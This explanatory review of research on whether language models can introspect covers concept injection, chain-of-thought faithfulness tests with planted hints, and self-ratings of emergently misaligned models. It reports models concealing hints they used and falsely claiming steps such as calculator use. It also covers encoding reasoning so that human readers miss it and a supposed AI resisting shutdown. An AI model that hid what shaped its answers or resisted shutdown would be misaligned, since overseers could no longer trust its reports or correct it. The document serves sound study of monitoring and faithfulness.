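Claude usually failed to detect weak injections, and strongly injected concepts dominated its answer. A strong injection of "vegetables" produced the reply "fruits and vegetables are good for me". After an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

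Successful answers often included vivid details. In one, Claude compared the injection to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. The experiment confirms only that the model noticed an injection and named the concept, and Lindsey warns that the model may have made up the other details.

### Telling intended words from planted ones

Lindsey also tested whether models consult their internal states without being asked to introspect. He gave Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in Claude's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say it, Claude usually called it an accident.

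Claude could have reached this verdict by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" didn't fit. Lindsey tested whether it also consulted its earlier activations by injecting the "bread" vector at the point where Claude had read the sentence. Claude then more often said it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting another word had less effect, and injecting "bread" only after the planted answer had no similar effect.

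Claude's judgement about what it had intended therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. This is better evidence of a useful ability than the main experiment, because the prompt didn't mention injected thoughts. But the result also shows how to fool the model. Claude explained an answer it hadn't given, like the people who defended a choice of photograph they hadn't made. The effect was strongest when the injection was made at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. Injections at the layer that had worked best in the main experiment didn't work here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

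### Why models so often answer "no"

Later researchers mostly used open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how one of them, Gemma 3 27B, detects injections. The researchers separated the network's activity into features and found a group that promotes the answer "no", which they call gates. The gates are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many other features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the strongest gates to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

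Gemma acquired this ability late in training. An early version, trained only to predict text, claimed to detect a thought on about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. OLMo began to distinguish trials with an injected thought from ordinary ones after a stage in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Pairs from any one subject area were enough to produce some of the ability, so the model apparently didn't need examples about introspection.

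Later training also teaches models to refuse some requests and to deny having thoughts. Earlier research found that refusals depend largely on a single direction in a model's activations. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Gemma both detected and named the concept in 24.1 per cent of injection trials, up from 4.6 per cent.

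Removing refusals may have only lowered Gemma's threshold for reporting injections, without making it better at sensing them. In the simplest statistical model of detection, a detector gives a positive response when a noisy, normally distributed signal passes a threshold. Take a detector with a detection rate of 63.8 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 7.3 per cent. If a stricter threshold cut its detection rate to 10.8 per cent, its false-alarm rate would be about 0.1 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from zero. This explanation fits Macar and colleagues' view that models can detect more than they normally report.

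*Latent Introspection* found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking the model about it, so the model had to rely on stored results of its earlier processing. The average probability that it would say "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. These figures rose to 39.9 and 0.8 per cent when the researchers added a document to the prompt that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

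The researchers also translated the activations at intermediate layers into word predictions, as though each layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply. Someone who read only Qwen's answers could have concluded that it had not detected the injection. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar result, in which language models don't report injected pain states.

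A prompt that helps one model can harm another. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Qwen did best, at 84 per cent, when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially prominent and added meaningless filler text. The filler can't have taught Qwen anything about introspection, so some of these changes may reflect only how readily a model says "yes".

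### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. After they allowed for its usual preference for "no", it appeared to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3 per cent accuracy. But the same injections raised the model's internal score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the question about injections and by 3.22 on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

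The researchers then used tasks in which a preference for answering "yes" wouldn't help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. Llama chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83 per cent of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first ten layers. The model therefore had information about the injection that wasn't in the text, although its answers to the yes-or-no question didn't reflect it. It may have picked whichever sentence attracted the most attention inside the network, which it could do without any notion of an injected thought.

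The evidence against a simple push towards "yes" is better in larger models. Lindsey found that injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, Gemma reported a thought both times. That couldn't happen if injections worked only by pushing the model towards "yes" along a single direction.

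Questions with obvious answers may be too easy to serve as a control. In *Latent Introspection*, injecting a concept hardly changed Qwen's answers to such questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used control questions that more closely resembled the original question. With one combination of injection layer and strength, Qwen3-235B said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection into another model as often as one into itself. At some layers, it reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it said "yes" to any of the control questions, so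 a push towards "yes" doesn't explain all of its reports. But a detection rate that ignores such controls overstates how often a model detects an injection.

### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts, and neither model reported an injection when there was none. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6 and 53.9 per cent of injections, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas they should have resembled the injected concept if the models could roughly identify it.

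Some changes to the experiment affected naming the concept much more than detecting the injection. When the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the later layers. Right guesses also came later in its answers than wrong ones. These results suggest that Qwen first reports that it noticed something, and the continuing injection then makes it more likely to say the right word, as it would in any conversation.

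Lindsey's tests with meaningless vectors fit this explanation. Opus 4.1 reported strong random vectors in 9 out of 100 trials. It named arbitrary words, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", for both random vectors and reversed concept vectors.

*Latent Introspection* seems to provide evidence to the contrary, because Qwen retained information about the concept after the injection ended. The researchers gave Qwen a list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. With the most favourable prompt, this choice was correct 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming" and 89 per cent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects without the model recognizing them. This seems right, since a lingering tendency to say "death" would be enough for Qwen to pick it from a list.

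### Reporting anything odd

The injection was the only unusual thing in Lindsey's main experiment, so a model could have passed by reporting an injection whenever anything seemed unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection, in which they told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. The researchers then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still scored close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

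A prompt about an obsession with bread probably changes a model's activations, so a report of an unusual thought isn't entirely wrong. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. Models also don't report every oddity. In one of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the model appeared to answer the researcher's introduction with a stray word such as "Bread" instead of "Ok", yet it raised no false alarms. The obsession trials show that models confuse two causes of an unusual state, not that they have no access to the state. But the confusion matters a great deal to anyone who wants a model to report tampering with its activations.

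Lindsey had suggested that models might use some kind of anomaly detector. He reasoned that the detector must have developed for another purpose, since training never included concept injections.

Training models on the injection task improves their scores but doesn't seem to give them much general self-knowledge. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small open model to detect injections with 100 per cent accuracy and name the concept with 84 per cent. Training on detection alone improved naming only a little, and neither kind of training helped much with controlling a concept.

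### Neurofeedback tests

In neurofeedback, people see a live score based on their brain activity and learn to change the score without knowing how researchers calculate it. Li Ji-An and other researchers adapted the idea to language models in 2025. They recorded a model's activations while it read sentences about good and bad conduct, and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to those activations. The model then saw some labelled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one. The researchers took the model's success as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

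Singh and colleagues showed that a model could learn the rule for the labels from the text alone. For example, telling a baby "I hate you" and telling it "I love you" produce different activations because one is cruel and the other kind. When the researchers instead based the labels on an arbitrary property of the activations, unrelated to good or bad conduct, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label. For another kind of label, a simple classifier given only the words did at least as well as the model.

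The same problem appeared in a test of whether models know how strongly they hold a belief. Llama 70B had to predict, for example, how firmly it would keep to Paris as the capital of France if the prompt said the capital was Rome. It chose the right one of three labels 46 per cent of the time, while a classifier that saw only the two names, "France" and "Rome" in this example, was right 50 per cent of the time.

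Ji-An's team also asked models to control their activations by writing a sentence that would get a particular label. A model can do this by choosing what to write about, such as kindness. Aoki and colleagues removed this shortcut by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100 based on its activations. It had to raise the score without knowing what it measured. In one test, the score depended on how closely the activations resembled those for positive sentences. The activations became more positive over time whether the researchers rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or gave random scores. Across four models and three sets of sentences, some differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

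Lindsey had more success when he told models what to think about. When he told Claude to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, it represented them more strongly than when he told it not to. But he named the concept in his instructions, so Claude didn't have to discover anything about its activations. Aoki and colleagues' models had to find out by trial and error what to change, and could have failed even if they could report some of their states.

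### Ratings of states that nobody injected

Injections are unlike anything a model encounters in normal use. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) instead studied four states that arise during ordinary conversation: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 3B. For each state, they found a direction in the activations that separates contrasting texts, such as happy and sad ones, and measured how far the model's activations pointed that way. They ran 40 ten-turn conversations on everyday subjects such as planning meals. At each turn, they asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9, with its earlier ratings hidden.

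The model's most likely digit was almost useless as a measure, because it was nearly always one of a few values. The researchers therefore calculated an average from the probability *P*(*i*) that the model gave to each digit *i*:

rating = 0 × *P*(0) + 1 × *P*(1) + … + 9 × *P*(9).

Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1. Its rating is 7.1. If the probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4, the rating rises to 7.4, although the most likely digit is still 7.

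Across the four states, these ratings correlated with the measured activations at 0.40 to 0.76. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations in the direction for one state, the rating for that state moved as expected. The reports therefore depended on the states, as Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection requires.

Privileged access is a stricter requirement. If a conversation is cheerful, someone who reads it might rate the model's wellbeing as accurately as the model does. It is also unclear how closely activations typical of happy text correspond to anything like a mood. Monitoring with this method requires the model's probabilities, which someone who only chats with the model can't see.

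### Replications outside Anthropic

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviews a year of injection experiments and repeats them on a wide range of models. Shiller also studies how models' habit of denying that they have mental states affects their answers, and tests how much of the apparent introspection other factors can explain. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these factors can account for much of it, although the question remains open.

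Although these replications succeeded, they weaken the case for introspection, because open models behave much as Claude does and researchers can look for other causes of the behaviour in them. For example, Llama 3.1 70B did considerably better than Claude on Singh and colleagues' version of the original test, yet it couldn't tell an injection from an odd prompt. If a model can pass the test without recognizing injections as such, Claude's success is weaker evidence of introspection too. How much weaker depends on how likely one thought introspection was beforehand. Shiller assumes that nobody should take for granted that current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who did expect it would have less reason to change their mind.

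Claude may still be different. Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than other Claude models in most of Lindsey's experiments, and injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions. But outsiders can't check, because injecting a concept requires access to a model's activations, which the leading companies don't give them for their strongest models. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiment on Claude for this reason. Shiller argues that researchers who have access must now show that their models are different. Anthropic could start by testing Claude with the prompts about an obsession and the questions about hands and cows.

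## Planted hints and the reasoning that models write down

Anyone can add a hint to a question and see whether Claude's answer changes, whereas outsiders can't inject a concept into Claude. If the answer changes, they can check whether the hint appears in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A chain of thought is faithful if it includes the factors that produced the answer.

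Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted cues in prompts, such as a supposed expert's opinion or worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the option the cue favoured, but their reasoning didn't mention the cue. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but used the hint anyway.

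### How the hint test works

The procedure in Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, is typical.

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint that points to another option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the case counts as influenced. If it stays with B or moves to D, the researcher sets the case aside.
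4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it admits relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

influenced answers whose reasoning admits the hint / all influenced answers.

The best-known results come from Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in April 2025. They tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned this 25 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, the figure was 39 per cent.

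Chen and colleagues corrected for answers that change by chance. Suppose a model moves to the hinted option on 100 questions and to each of the two remaining options on 10. About 10 of the 100 moves would probably have happened without the hint. If the reasoning mentions using the hint in 45 cases, the corrected rate is 45/90, or 50 per cent.

The models' unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than their faithful reasoning, so they weren't leaving out the hints for brevity. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning modestly more faithful, but the improvement levelled off. When models were instead trained to exploit hints, with rewards that depended only on their answers, they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

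*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than models without training in long reasoning, even after an adjustment for false positives. The adjustment is important because the faithfulness rate counts only answers that the hint changed, so a model that credited the hint every time, whether or not it had changed the answer, would score 100 per cent.

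### Results for newer models

Young ran the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Size didn't explain the differences, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

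Young also scored the same answers by searching the reasoning for keywords, and had a panel of three other models decide unclear cases. The two methods often gave different results.

| Hint | Admitted, according to Claude | Admitted, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
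| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counts any mention of what the professor believes, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can mention the professor's opinion, work through the question and then present the professor's answer as its own conclusion. The gap between 97.3 and 53.9 per cent therefore suggests that models rarely leave out the professor's opinion but often understate its influence.

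DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this experiment, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, or the model had changed. The choice of judge does affect the score. When researchers repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment in 2026, Claude 3 Opus rated R1's reasoning much less faithful than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did. In one transcript, R1 repeatedly concluded that a competent patient may refuse insulin, noted that a leaked grading program marked a different answer as correct, and eventually gave that answer. The newer judge counted this as admitting the hint, but the older one didn't, because R1 had argued against using it.

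That repetition covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. All thirty still followed some incorrect hints, although Anthropic had written that its recent models hardly used such hints any more, which would make the test uninformative. The newer Claude models did follow them less often than the older ones. The open models were the most likely to mention a hint they had followed, while GPT-5.6 rarely did. But OpenAI and Google show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, as does Anthropic for its newest models, so a model may have mentioned a hint in its full reasoning even if the summary leaves it out.

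All thirty models were also more faithful about incorrect hints than about correct ones. Young cites a more extreme result from an experiment with logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A model that receives a correct hint can often find good reasons for the answer, and its reasoning then looks complete without the hint. Experiments that use only wrong hints, like Young's, may therefore overstate how often models acknowledge hints in ordinary use, where most hints are probably meant to help.

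Models acknowledge the hint even less often in their final answers, which are all that most users read. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers.

Anthropic says that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 "is a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". A model with such reasoning can still score poorly on the hint test, because it can act exactly as its reasoning describes and still omit what influenced it. As of late 2026, reasoning models often mention a planted hint, but a reader can't take the lack of a mention as evidence that no hint or similar cue affected the answer.

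### The same answer to opposite questions

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". They chose pairs for which answering "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both, would be contradictory.

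In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense, and incorrectly answered no. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126.

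Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type by at least 5 points.
- The correct answer to the version it did worse on went against that lean.

By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49 per cent of the 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04 per cent (two pairs).

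That last figure isn't comparable with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25 per cent on the hint test. The hint test counts only answers that a hint changed, while this figure is a percentage of all pairs, the great majority of which the model answered consistently. The model also did well partly by declining to answer. With a small reasoning budget, it gave at least one non-answer on 27.1 per cent of the questions. With a budget about sixty times larger, that fell to 6.5 per cent, and slightly more pairs were unfaithful because the model sometimes made up reasons for an answer.

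A contradiction between two answers doesn't prove that the reasoning behind them was unfaithful. The wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls. If it recalls a different release date for a film each time and reasons from that date, its reasoning is wrong but may accurately reflect how it reached the answer. For the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts. In another 18 per cent, the model kept its facts but switched its argument, which differences in recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues could also partly detect the lean towards "yes" or "no" in a model's activations before it had written any reasoning, but they call their evidence for after-the-fact justification preliminary.

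### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred what influenced a model from changes in its answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation with its computation by tracing how features inside the model affect one another.

When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once. One path adds rough values, such as something near 36 and something near 60, to get an estimate of about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95.

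When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is correct, but the network didn't use it. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way to calculate during training.

Claude's answer is a confabulation if it is read as an account of what happened inside the network. Anyone who had been to school could have given it, just as outsiders could have given many of the explanations in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. One could still defend the answer, since most people who ask how to get 95 want a method they can check.

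### Reasoning that produces the answer

If Claude had written out the carrying before it answered, the same words might have been accurate. Once the model has written "carry the 1", it can use that 1 in the next step. Written reasoning can be a computation that the answer depends on, as in this case, or a report about a computation inside the network.

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to cut the reasoning short. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) did this after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the model gives its final answer after the first of ten sentences, and keeps giving it after each later one, the other nine probably made no difference. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. Reasoning that the model writes after settling on an answer isn't needed to reach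 that answer, but it can still describe the real grounds for it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting text into models' reasoning reliably changed their answers. When asked about it, the models seldom acknowledged the influence, and they almost never did so when the inserted text was blatantly misaligned. Someone reading the reasoning could therefore have seen what changed the answer, even though the model's later explanation usually left it out.

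Reading a model's reasoning is most useful when the model can't solve the problem without writing. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it produces the next token. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and work from them. A hint such as "the answer is C" needs no steps, so the model can use it without mentioning it.

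METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this idea. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three models math problems too hard for them to solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues were as simple as those in the usual hint test, while others took work to decipher. The problems were not multiple choice, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

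METR distinguishes admitting the use of a clue from showing the steps of the calculation. Suppose the clue says that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. A model might write that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, giving 16, and then add 7 to get 23. The model misreports where the sum came from, but it writes out the whole calculation, and a reader can see that the calculation is unrelated to the original problem.

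Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out steps, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also had a second model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. The second model correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. Even when the clue was simple enough to use without writing out steps, it identified about 99 per cent of the runs that used one.

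Such a detector would still raise many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would flag 99 of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 376 of the other 9,900. The experiment also used unusual prompts that encouraged the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time. Those prompts may also have made Claude 3.7 Sonnet mention the clues more often.

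*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a related objection to the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument seems right if faithful reasoning only has to show the main steps that led to the answer. It is less convincing if the hint was the main step, as it probably was when a model switched from its own answer to one suggested by a professor.

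Long reasoning can also include steps the model never took. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes another result from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a problem that was too hard for it, the model guessed the answer but wrote that it had used a calculator. When the researchers gave it an answer to check, it worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would justify it.

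Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar gap in a proof by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The task was to find every positive whole number *n* for which 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its answer, *n* = 1, was correct, but the examination appears nowhere in its reasoning. A reader can catch this because the proof visibly lacks steps it needs, but would see no such gap if a model left a planted hint out of its written reasoning.

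Readers also depend on models writing their steps in ordinary language. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text that looks innocent to a human reader. METR's results apply to models that weren't encoding their reasoning this way.

### Training models to explain their choices

Developers could train models to give better reports. In 2025, Turpin and colleagues introduced verbalization fine-tuning, which trains models to report when a cue in the prompt has influenced them. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, this training reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88 to 6 per cent. But a model could achieve this by learning to mention every suspicious cue, which would help a human reviewer without improving the model's access to what had influenced it.

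Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made guessing much harder. They introduced the design that Atkinson and colleagues later used with Gregor Samsa and his washing machines, in which a model learns a fictional character's choices but never sees the random weights behind them. Each option's score is

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where *x* is how much of a feature the option has and *w* is the weight the character gives that feature, from −100 to 100. Take just two features of a flat, and suppose Macbeth gives floor space a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40. A flat with 0.9 of the first and 0.8 of the second scores 72 − 32 = 40. One with 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 4 = 36, so he chooses the first.

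The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters. They then estimated the models' weights from the models' new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations what weights they were using. Next, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested whether this training improved reports about new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what such a person would want. The table shows the correlation between reported and actual weights.

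| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted preferences, after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted preferences, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the planted weights, so the trained models must have drawn on something they had learned from the choices. Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught the models to describe his preferences without introspecting on how they choose. Choosing and describing might then be two separate habits that agree because the models learned both from the same examples.

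The improvement for existing preferences is more useful in practice but easier to explain as better guessing. Most models probably have similar ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. Training on reports may have taught GPT-4o to express these common-sense ideas as weights from −100 to 100, which would make its reports more accurate without giving it better access to its own choices. A comparison with a second model, like the one Binder and colleagues made, could test this, but Plunkett and colleagues didn't run one.

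Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared models in this way in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, but with a different kind of explanation. They trained several models to describe what activates each of a set of features inside Llama 3.1 8B. For example, if a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". Each model received the feature's vector as part of its input.

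A copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained in this way scored 76.2 out of 100 for its descriptions. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another company, scored 70.3. The much larger and more capable Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a converter to translate the 8B model's activations into the 70B model's format. The biggest differences appeared when the models described whole activation patterns, a kind of input they hadn't trained on. On a separate measure, the copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7, the 70B model 33.8 at best and Qwen 21.1.

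General ability doesn't explain these results, since a more capable model did worse. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model, scored 77.0 on the features and 49.3 on the whole patterns, practically the same as the model explaining itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from compatible activations, which closely related models share. This is a form of access, because the model can use the information in the vector directly instead of learning a new format. The access isn't strictly privileged, since a closely related model has it too. The results also don't show that a model detects its own states as it works, because the researchers chose the vector and supplied it to the model.

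In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, which is closer to the hint test, the explaining model had to say whether removing part of a prompt, such as "Hint: B", would change the original model's answer. Li and colleagues report that models had an advantage in explaining themselves here too, whereas Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when their models predicted the effects of edits to a prompt. Someone with access to the model can also delete the hint and ask again, which is how Li and colleagues obtained the correct answers for training.

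## Training a model on descriptions of itself

Changing a model's behaviour can change how it describes itself, even if nobody trains it on self-reports. In January 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices or insecure code. The examples never named the behaviour they showed, but the models could describe it afterwards. Training a model on text about how AI systems behave can also change its behaviour, so a false description can become true because the model was trained on it.

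### Self-ratings of models that became harmful

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tests whether such models describe themselves as harmful, and whether they stop doing so after further training makes them less harmful.

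Researchers trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. Then they trained the same models on the same questions and tasks with correct answers and secure code. At each stage, the models answered 320 provocative prompts ten times each, and a judge model scored the most harmful of the ten answers. The models also rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. The table shows averages across the three sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

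| | After the bad examples | After the corrected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia models: harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia models: self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code models: harmfulness of answers | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code models: self-rating | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. The largest trivia model recovered almost completely, with its harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18. But in the smaller models, self-ratings improved much more than behaviour did. The smallest code model was slightly more harmful after the corrected examples (0.23) than before (0.21). A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

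Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may have learned to call themselves misaligned as another habit, without examining themselves. The trivia models' ratings may even be right by accident, because a model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might also give the wrong answer when asked whether it is helpful or unhelpful. The largest trivia model did give itself its worst rating, 0.89, on that scale. This explanation works less well for the code models, which had learned to write bad code rather than false answers. The experiment doesn't show privileged access in either case, because it measured accuracy against an outside judge that had read the answers.

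### Acting by predicting a character

Descriptions of AI assistants may change how a model behaves, because a language model works by continuing text. If the prompt introduces a reply from an AI assistant, the model continues with what such an assistant would probably say, based on what it learned about AI assistants from its training text. Software then shows the continuation to the user or carries it out as a command, so the model's prediction of the assistant becomes the assistant's behaviour.

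Suppose the AI resists being shut down in most of the stories a model was trained on. If the model predicts that the assistant it is playing will resist too, then the assistant does. The stories now describe the model correctly, even though they were fiction written by people who knew nothing about it.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* uses this argument to define an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. Such a belief is a kind of fixed point. "I grab that glass of water" qualifies if believing it reliably moves the hand, but "The sun will rise" doesn't. "I will be hydrated" would also qualify, so the post limits actions to the smallest set of such beliefs through which the others come true. A goal is then something the agent expects to happen and that depends on its actions.

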